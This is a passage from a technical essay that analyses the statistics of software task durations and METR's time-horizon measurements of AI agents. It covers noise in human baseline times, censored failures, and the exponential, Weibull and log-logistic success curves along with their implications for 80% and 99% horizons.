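Several smaller collections measure time more closely. *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) compares planned and actual schedules at one software company, Landmark Graphics. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) analyzes ten years of tasks at Cullum's software company, SiP, including bug fixes, enhancements and internal support. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) proposes that overruns are lognormal and tries the model on a dataset from the web. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (Vazquez, 2023)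 uses construction schedules with at least 1,000 activities each.

| Source | Quantity | Sample | Distribution | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Schedule overrun | 106 projects | Lognormal | σ ≈ 0.6 |
| Jones and Cullum | Hours worked, for a given estimate | 10,266 tasks | Lognormal assumed here | σ ≈ 0.65 for 1-hour estimates, 1.0 for 100-hour estimates |
| Bernhardsson | Task overrun | One online dataset | Student's t for the logarithm | σ ≈ 1.1 if lognormal |
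| Vazquez | Planned duration of activities | 118 schedules | Power law above 10 days | α ≈ 1.5 |
| Vazquez | Delays to activities | Construction records | Lognormal | σ = 1.2 |

The first three spreads are rough calculations from published averages, using the lognormal's ratio of mean to geometric mean, e^(σ²/2). SiP tasks estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, with a geometric mean of 1.1, which gives σ ≈ 0.65. Those estimated at 100 hours took 63 hours on average, with a geometric mean of 38, which gives σ ≈ 1.0. Longer tasks were therefore less predictable, even though most finished early. For Little's projects, a log spread of about 0.6 is consistent with both the mean overrun of 2.0 and the largest overrun, close to 7.

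Spreads of this size are heavy-tailed, but a few hundred tasks are enough to estimate the mean fairly precisely. However, these figures describe how much tasks differ from their estimates. The durations themselves vary far more, from under an hour to hundreds of hours across all of SiP's tasks.

Bernhardsson concluded that the mean overrun of a software task, measured as the ratio of actual to estimated time, is infinite. In the data, the median ratio was 1 and the mean was 1.81. A lognormal distribution with those values has a 99th percentile of about 13. The logarithms of the ratios had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, so Bernhardsson fitted Student's t-distribution to them instead, which raised the 99th percentile to 32 and the 99.99th to 55 million. Under that fit, one in 10,000 tasks estimated at a day would take more than 150,000 years. The infinite mean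 comes from choosing the t-distribution. Its tails follow a power law, so converting the logarithms back into ratios gives an infinite mean whatever the data. Bernhardsson acknowledges that the model is a big "if" and suggests that some tasks may be impossible.

The durations in the construction schedules have a tail with an exponent low enough for infinite variance. But these are planned durations, which depend on how finely planners divide the work. Vazquez simulated a project in which someone repeatedly picks an activity at random and splits it in half, and this alone produced a power law with an exponent of 1.3. The tail may therefore reflect how people write schedules more than how long the work takes. Vazquez also combined the planned durations with lognormal delays to forecast late completion. The model gave one project a 95% chance of finishing more than 42 years late and another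 a 95% chance of finishing more than 13 years late, which is hard to believe.

Cullum's account of SiP suggests one reason why schedules might have thinner tails than costs. The company released software every three to four weeks. When a task looked unlikely to be finished by an approaching deadline, the company could assign more developers, and staff often worked overtime. A difficult task therefore took more hours of work but still ended on time. If large projects behave similarly, fixed deadlines turn some of the potential delay into extra cost.

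### What the records leave out

The longest projects are among the most likely to be missing from the data. In 1996 the UK's Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters ordered a £1 billion system for paying benefits. They abandoned it in 1999, when it was by then forecast to go live three years late and 30% over budget, so its full duration is a censored observation. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out terminated projects because organizations seldom have final figures for them, and argued that including them would make the results look worse. They are probably right, and the share of projects left out is large. Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite surveys by the software researcher Capers Jones in which between 13% and 29% of projects were cancelled.

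Managers can make this problem worse by sensibly cancelling projects. Bernhardsson (2022), in *σ-driven project management*, calculated when to give up on a project if the ratio of actual to estimated time is lognormal, all projects are equally valuable, and nobody can measure progress until the work is done. With σ = 1, managers should stop at 3.2 times the estimate, and 88% of projects finish. With σ = 1.4, they should stop at 0.72 times the estimate, and only 41% finish. An analyst who saw only the completed projects in the second case would find no overruns, even though the underlying tail is heavier.

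*A statistical framework for analyzing the duration of software projects* (Sentas, Angelis and Stamelos, 2008) applies survival analysis, which can use censored observations. Survival analysis usually assumes that cancellation is unrelated to the remaining work, but SiP's records show how this assumption can fail. Staff entered large requests as placeholder tasks with rough estimates. If the client wanted the work, staff cancelled the placeholder and replaced it with several smaller tasks. The 166 cancelled tasks therefore include large pieces of work that went ahead as smaller tasks, and the list of completed tasks makes the work look shorter than it was.

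Calendar dates create the opposite error because the time between them includes waiting. One SiP task took 1.75 hours of a developer's time, but more than ten months passed between its recorded start and completion. A tail fitted to those dates would mostly reflect queues and priorities. To compare people with agents, an analyst needs the hours worked. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes a better source, which covers 61,817 tasks from 45 projects and records interruptions and breaks as well as start and end times.

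Even recorded hours are approximate. Developers at SiP usually entered their actual hours at the end of the day and had to account for all seven hours of the working day. Six values account for 54% of all estimates, with peaks at 7, 14, 21 and 28 hours because these are whole working days. This rounding hardly affects a tail that extends to hundreds of hours, but it can badly distort ratios for short tasks. Bernhardsson dropped tasks with estimates of seven hours or less from the histogram, partly because of a spike at exactly seven.

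Selection also affects which projects enter the data. The 1,471 projects had a median planned cost of $3.3 million and an average of $122 million, so they are poor evidence about a programmer's ordinary week. Only 8% of the firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached for their sample of 5,392 projects took part, and the researchers expect that firms willing to share records manage projects better than most. The opposite bias may affect the widely quoted surveys by the Standish Group, a consultancy, which critics say overrepresent failures. Some analysts also remove extreme values. According to Budzier and Flyvbjerg, one study of company portfolios excluded almost half its sample as outliers before fitting a model.

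Organizations also differ so much that pooled records may not represent any of them. Budzier and Flyvbjerg report that at one company, 867 projects overspent by 286% on average, although the median project was 38% under budget. At another, the average overspend was 16% and the median project was 2% under budget. In a pooled sample, the first company would supply most of the tail, and the fitted exponent would greatly overstate the second company's risk.

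## How long people take on the same task

Project records almost never show several people doing the same job, so they mix the difficulty of the work with the skill and luck of whoever did it. METR's baselines separate these better because several people attempt each task from the same starting point. Two successful attempts at the same task typically differ in duration by a factor of about two. This difference is large enough to affect time horizons but far less extreme than the cost overruns of IT projects.

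### Who METR times, and what it pays for

Most of METR's longer tasks come from HCAST, its suite of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. Contractors work on them in the same computing environment as the agents, while METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. According to Kwa and colleagues, the contractors earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. They can drop a task, and are paid for at most eight hours on each one.

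In RE-Bench, a handful of machine learning research problems, contractors get a fixed eight hours to reach the best score they can, and their average score becomes the threshold for success. METR lists all of these tasks at eight hours, so they provide no evidence about how much completion times vary. For tasks of 30 seconds or less, METR's own staff do the work on a web page with an accurate timer, with three or four attempts per task.

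For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues gathered 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Of these, 286 succeeded, or roughly three or four for each task with a baseline. One of METR's researchers said baselining cost over $150,000.

For the 29% of tasks without a valid baseline, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality-assurance test that did not follow the baseline rules. It relies on these substitutes most for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more.

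Some of the substitutes are questionable. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that no contractor completed under baseline conditions. The contributor had to recruit a tester, and METR paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the tester but worries about the incentive. METR's data also list the easy version of this task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

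### How far apart the times are

In its March note, METR modelled the time of each successful baseline as the task's true length multiplied by a random lognormal factor. The true length is unknown, so METR substituted the geometric mean of the task's baseline times. From tasks with several successful baselines, it estimated a log spread σ of 0.78. The lognormal fitted reasonably well, and METR saw no clear sign that the spread differed between tasks.

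METR measured the error of expert time estimates by comparing them with later baselines. The errors had a log spread of 1.05, close to the 1.0 for tasks that developers at SiP had estimated at 100 hours.

A normal variable falls within 1.28 standard deviations of its mean 80% of the time. So 80% of single baselines should lie within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.78), or 2.7, of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 3.8. METR rounds these to 3 and 4. Averaging the logarithms of n independent baselines divides the log spread by √n.

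| Source of the human time | Log spread of the error | 80% of values fall within a factor of | 80% range if the true length is 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of four baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 | 4.9 to 13 hours |
| One baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 | 2.9 to 22 hours |
| Expert's estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 2.1 to 31 hours |

A lognormal with σ = 0.78 is heavy-tailed by definition, but only mildly so. The slowest 1% of attempts would account for about 6% of the total time.

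The spread of 0.78 applies only to people like METR's contractors, who are new to each task. Kwa and colleagues also gave contractors a few real issues from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A maintainer fixed one error about a missing file in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. If 81 minutes were typical for contractors, a log spread of 0.78 would mean that fewer than one in 5,000 would be as fast as the maintainer. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so a time horizon seems to correspond to how long a newcomer would take.

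Completion times on short tasks also include overhead that has little to do with the difficulty of the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Why the longest listed times are probably too long

A task can rank among the longest on a list because it is long or because someone overestimated its length. Overestimates are therefore more common among the longest listed times than in the list as a whole, even if estimates are right on average.

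The size of this effect depends on how noisy the listed times are. Suppose the true lengths of a suite's tasks are lognormal, with a median of one hour and a log spread of 1.5, and an expert estimates that one task takes 16 hours, with an error spread of 1.05. The best guess for the logarithm of the task's true length is then ln 16 multiplied by 0.67, which is 1.5²/(1.5² + 1.05²). That corresponds to 6.4 hours. If the 16 hours came from four baselines instead, the multiplier would be 0.94 and the best guess 13.4 hours.

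METR relied on estimates alone for 26 of its 31 longest tasks, so the larger correction is more relevant. METR agrees that it probably overestimated how long most of the longest tasks take. But it also leaves failed attempts out of its averages, which makes tasks look shorter.

### Typical time and expected time

How much METR's use of the geometric mean shortens human times depends on the spread. Suppose a task's times are lognormal with median T. The arithmetic mean of n baselines then averages T · e^(σ²/2). The logarithm of their geometric mean has variance σ²/n, so the geometric mean itself averages T · e^(σ²/(2n)). The ratio of the two is

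e^(σ²(1 − 1/n)/2).

With σ = 0.78 and four baselines, the ratio is 1.26, close to the 25% increase that METR estimated. The ratio is 1 with one baseline and approaches 1.36 as the number of baselines grows.

The typical time is better for ranking tasks by difficulty, because one person getting stuck shouldn't make a task look much harder. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than the arithmetic mean. Budgeting labor still requires the expected hours. For 100 tasks with a median time of four hours each and σ = 0.78, a company should expect to pay for about 540 hours of human work, not 400.

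If every task had the same spread and the same number of baselines, changing the type of average would multiply all human times by one constant. The 50% and 80% horizons would rise by the same factor, while the slope of the success curve and the growth rate of horizons would stay the same.

### The attempts that fail

Nearly half of people's attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and the success rate on the longer tasks was often below 50%. METR leaves the failed attempts out of its human times, although each one is a censored observation.

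Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 6 hours, and a fourth gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the three successes is 3.3 hours. A survival analysis finds the median that makes all four results most likely, using the probability density at the three finishing times and the probability P(X > 8) for the fourth person. With σ = 0.78, that median is 4.6 hours, 40% longer than the geometric mean. If the fourth person had given up after one hour, it would be only 3.4 hours, because the task would be expected to take more than an hour anyway.

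Leaving out failures can also make two very different tasks look alike. The HCAST contributor imagines one task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100, with every duration in each range equally likely. If everyone has to stop at eight hours, the successful times have the same distribution for both tasks, with a geometric mean of about 4 hours. Without the limit, the geometric means would be 4.8 and 39 hours. Counting the failures would distinguish the tasks, because 78% of people would finish the first in time and only 7% would finish the second.

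Kwa and colleagues left failures out partly because they would have needed many more attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task depends on the time spent. They also wanted to exclude failures that weren't relevant to agents. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged such failures, because a contractor could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving to another task.

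Missing expertise is a good reason to exclude an attempt, because human time means the time a skilled person needs. A web developer's failure to speed up graphics-card code is little evidence of how long a specialist would need. Boredom is a weaker reason, because someone who quits out of boredom after six hours has still shown that six hours were not enough.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates how long tasks take, especially long ones. When they fitted a success curve to the contractors as if the contractors were agents, the 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, although contractors could be paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because of the incentives. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for failed attempts would raise agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

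The missing attempts also limit what we can learn about extreme delays from the lognormal fit. For a task with a median time of two hours, the eight-hour limit removes attempts longer than four times the median, or about 4% of attempts under the lognormal. If the true distribution were a power law with α = 1.5 beyond this point, the successful baselines would look the same, but the chance of taking more than 40 times the median would be about one in 840 instead of one in 900,000. The expected time would rise from 1.36 to 1.59 times the median.

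### How errors in human times affect horizons

Random errors in human times flatten the success curve, because they put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones. A flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon. For the most capable agents, the errors also tend to raise the 50% horizon, because these agents get credit for completing tasks that are shorter than their listed times.

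The simpler of METR's two methods for estimating the size of the effect treats every task listed at more than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that the high figures don't come from wild overestimates of long tasks. But once every task is capped at eight hours, any horizon above that is an extrapolation of the fitted curve.

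The other method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds more noise to the human times and measures how the horizon changes. METR multiplied each human time by a random lognormal factor, using a variance of 0.78²/n for tasks with n successful baselines and 1.05² for estimates. It created 200 data sets at each of several noise levels and calculated the horizon for each. It then fitted an exponential curve to the horizon as a function of added noise, and extended it back to the point where the original noise would be zero.

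The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the longest of any model at the time, by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. It raised the model's 80% horizon by 9%. When METR gave all models a common slope, the uncorrected 50% horizon was already lower, and the correction changed it by only 6%, to a similar 7 hours 51 minutes. Noise had little effect on the 50% horizon for models before Claude Opus 4.5.

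METR estimates that correcting for noise would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The backward extrapolation goes beyond any noise level that METR could test. In simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left Claude Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty from having so few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon.

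METR's noise correction doesn't include failed baselines, which would raise horizons. Combining a 30% reduction with ErnestScribbler's increase of 28% to 47% would leave horizons between 10% lower and 3% higher than METR's figures. This calculation is rough because the two adjustments come from separate analyses and may overlap.

The growth rate of horizons is less sensitive to these errors. The suite's human times span a factor of roughly 10,000, so METR expects even an error that grew with task length to have little effect on the long-run doubling time. No variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by 10% or more.

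Estimates of recent growth are less certain because they depend more on long tasks that nobody has timed. METR's Tom Cunningham points out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of these tasks could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger contractors may have done the harder tasks. In that case, the listed times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and agents' horizons would have grown faster than METR estimates. Testing this would require data that METR has not released.

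## Success curves and what they predict for very short and very long tasks

Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, an evaluator would need a curve to turn an agent's successes and failures into a time horizon. Analysts have fitted three main curves to METR's data: an exponential, a Weibull and METR's own logistic curve. The three are fairly similar near the 50% horizon, but their predictions for one-minute and month-long tasks differ by large factors. METR's suite has too few tasks at either extreme to show which curve is right.

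### A half-life for agents

The exponential is the simplest of the three. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human time. If h is the 50% horizon, the success curve is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The hazard is constant at ln 2/h, where h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

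The hazard would be constant if a task were a long series of equally risky steps and the agent had to get every one right. A constant hazard would suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

Ord drew the exponential over METR's charts for six agents and judged by eye that it fit about as well as METR's curve overall, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable number instead of two, but called for a formal test. Under the exponential, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

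The constant-hazard model fitted people's results less well. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that pooling people of different ability would slow the decline in success rate even if each person had a constant hazard.

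Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the exponential on a different kind of task, the mathematical programming puzzles on the Project Euler website. They defined each puzzle's human time as the geometric mean of its five fastest recorded solution times. For each of 22 AI configurations, they sorted up to 50 puzzles into six groups by human time and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate. The median R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was 0.92.

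This supports the exponential, but only modestly. Each line had at most six points, and Holmes and Schmitt had to drop any group with no successes, because zero has no logarithm. The results also depended on the grouping. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the half-life was 3.8 hours with five groups and 5.0 hours with eight. As Holmes and Schmitt point out, a Project Euler puzzle usually depends on a single insight, so a good fit on these puzzles is weak support for the idea that a task is a long series of risky steps.

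### A hazard that falls

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. In terms of the 50% horizon, the Weibull success curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

With a shape k of 1, this is Ord's exponential. With k below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on.

Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was about 0.37. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but k was unrelated to model size. Hamilton inferred that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while agents keep making random errors throughout. A rerun in February with newer METR data changed the results little.

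The human estimate of k = 0.37 calls for caution. With a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it predicts a 22% success rate at 12 hours, which matches the contractors' results, but it also predicts that skilled people fail 12% of one-minute tasks. If METR's pay scheme led some contractors to give up early, that would also lower k, even if people were no better than agents at correcting errors.

Hamilton's analysis changed Ord's mind. In February, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since the Weibull includes the exponential as a special case and can't fit worse. However, these are hazards of the fitted curve, and Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mix of tasks with different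 constant hazards can produce the same curve.

### METR's log-logistic curve

METR's formula, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), is the survival curve of the log-logistic distribution, but it comes from the tradition of educational testing. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, points out that it is close to a model used in that field since the 1960s, which relates a student's ability to the difficulty of an exam question. The formula assumes that each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, 2^(−β). It does not describe what happens as an agent works.

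With β = 0.8, a typical slope for METR's agents, that factor is 0.57. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, which is equivalent to β = 0.87 if the figure is per doubling.

Hamilton compared the log-logistic with the Weibull, and each fitted better for seven models. The log-logistic scored slightly better overall on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters.

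The tie is unsurprising, because the two curves can be almost identical around the 50% horizon, h. At t = h, success falls by β/4 per unit of ln t under the log-logistic and by k · (ln 2)/2 under the Weibull. These slopes are equal when k = β/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72β. A log-logistic with β = 0.8 therefore has the same slope at h as a Weibull with k = 0.58, which is close to the 0.6 that agents cluster around, according to Ord.

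### One agent, three curves

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or 960 minutes. To find its horizon at another level of reliability q, set S(t) = q and solve for t:

- Exponential: t = h · ln(1/q)/ln 2
- Weibull: t = h · (ln(1/q)/ln 2)^(1/k)
- Log-logistic: t = h · ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

For the 99% horizon, ln(1/q)/ln 2 is 0.0145 and (1 − q)/q is 1/99. With k = 0.6 and β = 0.8, the horizons are

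- Exponential: 960 × 0.0145 = 14 minutes
- Weibull: 960 × 0.0145^1.67 = 0.83 minutes, or 50 seconds
- Log-logistic: 960 × (1/99)^1.25 = 3 minutes

For a task of 128 hours, eight times the 50% horizon, the chances of success are

- Exponential: 2^(−8) = 0.4%
- Weibull: 2^(−8^0.6) = 2^(−3.48) = 9%
- Log-logistic: 1/(1 + 8^0.8) = 1/6.28 = 16%

The same formulas give the rest of the table.

| | Exponential | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
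|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 90% horizon | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 1 hour |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% horizon | 83 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Success on a 30-hour task | 27% | 36% | 38% |
| Success on a 128-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 16% |

On very short tasks, the chance of failure under all three curves is roughly proportional to task length raised to a power: 1 for the exponential, k for the Weibull and β for the log-logistic. Cutting the chance of failure tenfold therefore requires tasks 10 times shorter under the exponential, 18 times shorter under this log-logistic and 46 times shorter under this Weibull. A small difference in the fitted slope produces a large difference in the 99% horizon and a larger one in the 99.9% horizon.

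Ord put the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic's, while in this example it is a little over a quarter. Raising β from 0.8 to 1.13 would produce Ord's ratio. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible a priori, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

The gap between the log-logistic and the Weibull keeps growing on very long tasks because only the log-logistic has a power-law tail. For a task of 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work, this agent has a 3.5% chance of success under the log-logistic and 0.02% under the Weibull.

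### How failures on easy tasks change the horizon

In its March note, METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit. They included the Weibull and a curve with a maximum success rate of 99.5%, as well as several methods that assume no formula, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon varied by a factor of 2. The estimates for most other models varied less.

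This variation is small compared with the uncertainty about which tasks to include. Cotra reports a 95% interval for the same model's 50% horizon whose upper end is 12 times its lower end. METR found that leaving out the 34 tasks with public solutions cut the model's 50% horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of its strong performance on a few RE-Bench tasks.

Most of the alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons, and many raised their 80% horizons, because the standard logistic fit is sensitive to agents' occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial. A failure with a predicted probability of 0.1% reduces the log-likelihood by ln 1,000, or 6.9, while one with a predicted probability of 50% reduces it by only 0.69. The large penalties for failures on easy tasks make the best-fitting curve flatter, which lowers predicted success on short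 tasks and raises it on long ones.

METR showed the effect by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The altered results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The slope β implied by these horizons rose from about 0.6 to between 0.9 and 1.0.

One remedy is to cap the success rate that the curve can predict. METR chose a cap of 99.5% partly because some research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If agents have a similar minimum error rate, they cannot reach 99.9% reliability on any task, however short, so they have no 99.9% horizon.

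### One slope for all agents

METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each agent. To test whether this helps, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to an agent's results on the remaining tasks, and predicted the results on the missing family. A log-logistic with a single slope for all agents predicted most accurately. The Weibull and most of the other logistic fits were slightly less accurate and performed about as well as one another.

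Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this in their own test, where the common slope beat separate slopes on eleven of twelve measures of predictive accuracy. Differences between agents' fitted slopes therefore seem to be mostly noise. This may explain a result that puzzled Ord. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, which suggested a k closer to humans', yet Hamilton's estimate of its k was similar to other agents'.

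If every agent's success curve has the same slope, the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is the same for all of them. METR's figures imply a common slope of about 0.84, which lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8.4 and raises its 80% horizon from 1.2 hours to 1.6. The effect is larger for a 100-hour task, where the predicted success rate falls from 22% to 11%. Much of the higher figure comes from failures on tasks that take people a few minutes, which flatten the model's own curve.

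Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings of human time raise difficulty more than others, which even a model with a common slope doesn't allow for. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all agents. On this curve, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly with log time below and above that range. The curve predicted better than the straight line on all twelve measures, and much of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the two models' fitted success curves were nearly the same.

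The flat stretch still matters for the strongest agents because their high-reliability horizons may lie within it. If an agent succeeds almost equally often on 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a tiny change in its measured success rate could move its 99% horizon from one end of that range to the other. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could also have flat or steep stretches for tasks longer than those in the suite.

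### A dispute over the 80% horizon

Tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) on a task of average difficulty for its length. If its odds are ten times better on half the tasks of that length and ten times worse on the other half, it succeeds on 98% of the easier half and 29% of the harder half, for an average of 63%.

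Moss fitted a model that accounts for differences in task difficulty. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for tasks drawn at random. The second figure is the relevant one for predicting how often an agent will succeed. Moss concluded that METR's estimate of 15 minutes was too high by roughly an order of magnitude.

METR's researchers replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, because they fit it to every run on every task. Moss agreed that the curve does not describe only tasks of average difficulty, but not that it matches the random-task version. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The disagreement probably arises because Moss's model treats errors in estimated human times as differences in difficulty,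 which makes tasks of the same length look more varied than they are.

The dispute shows that 80% horizons are uncertain by more than a factor of 2, even though the results include many tasks that agents complete about 80% of the time.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

METR does not publish 99% horizons. In its January note, it estimated that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human completion times. A simple calculation gives a similar number. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so even a perfect score on 300 tasks would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the agent is at least 99% reliable.

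METR's suite had only 228 tasks. Running each task more often would not make up for the small number, because an agent that always solves one task may always fail another of the same length. If the suite lacks the kind of task that an agent fails, the agent's measured reliability will be too high.

Errors in the tasks are just as serious. METR says that the share of broken, unfair or wrongly scored tasks would have to be far below 1% to measure a 99% horizon. If 2% of tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

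For the agent with the 16-hour horizon, the exponential predicts an average of 0.2 failures on 300 one-minute tasks, the log-logistic 1.2 and the Weibull 3.4. Chance alone could easily hide the difference between the last two. One broken task in every 200 would add another 1.5 failures, enough to make a log-logistic agent look much like a Weibull one. Hamilton estimates that when failures are as rare as one in 10,000, telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

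METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. It still expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other. This follows under any of the three curves if the slope stays constant, because every horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. The growth rate of the 99% horizon may therefore be easier to estimate than its length.

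At the long end of the curve, there is too little data to choose between the models. No task in the older suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and at that length the Weibull and the log-logistic give the example agent almost the same chance of success. At 128 hours they predict 9% and 16%, but a standard statistical test would need about 150 diverse tasks of that length to tell them apart reliably. Timing one person on each task would take about 19,000 hours of work, even if everyone succeeded.

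## What repeated runs and controlled tests reveal about failure within a task

Success curves compare tasks of different lengths, so they cannot show directly whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. The falling hazard of the fitted curves could mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, which is how Hamilton and Ord interpreted it. The same curves would also result if the risk were constant within every task but some tasks were harder than others. Repeated runs of the same task can partly separate these explanations, and experiments that score every step can do so more directly.

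### How constant hazards produce a falling one

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within every task. The half-life is 8 hours on half of its tasks and 1 hour on the other half, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart in advance.

| Length of task | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Average success | Relative drop from tasks one hour shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 29% |
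| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 9% |

The agent's hourly risk of failure is always 8% on the easier tasks and 50% on the harder ones. The average success rate declines more slowly at long lengths because almost all the remaining successes are on easier tasks. This makes the hourly risk appear to fall from 29% to 9% as the agent works.

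With enough kinds of task, constant hazards can reproduce METR's curve exactly. If the tasks' hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the earlier formula for a gamma mixture reduces to 1/(1 + t/h), which is the log-logistic curve with β = 1. Zhao shows that mixtures of constant hazards can produce every log-logistic curve with slope β ≤ 1 and every Weibull curve with shape k ≤ 1. When β is below 1, the distribution of hazards is heavy-tailed and has an infinite mean.

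The hazard within each task could even be rising. If success within tasks follows Weibull curves with a common shape k, some distribution of hidden difficulty will produce METR's curve whenever k is at least the curve's slope, β. A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. The slope determines the direction only when it is above 1, because k must then also be above 1 and the hazard must be rising. GPT-5's slope was 1.11 on METR's older set of tasks but 0.79 on the enlarged one, so the result depends on which tasks are used.

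Zhao also simulated an agent with constant hazards and fitted a single Weibull curve to its results. The fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 typical of real agents. Hamilton's estimates are therefore not evidence that hazards fall within tasks.

### Agreement between runs

Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its runs at tasks of a certain length. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, two runs of the same task will both succeed 50% of the time. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task on any run, both runs will succeed 25% of the time.

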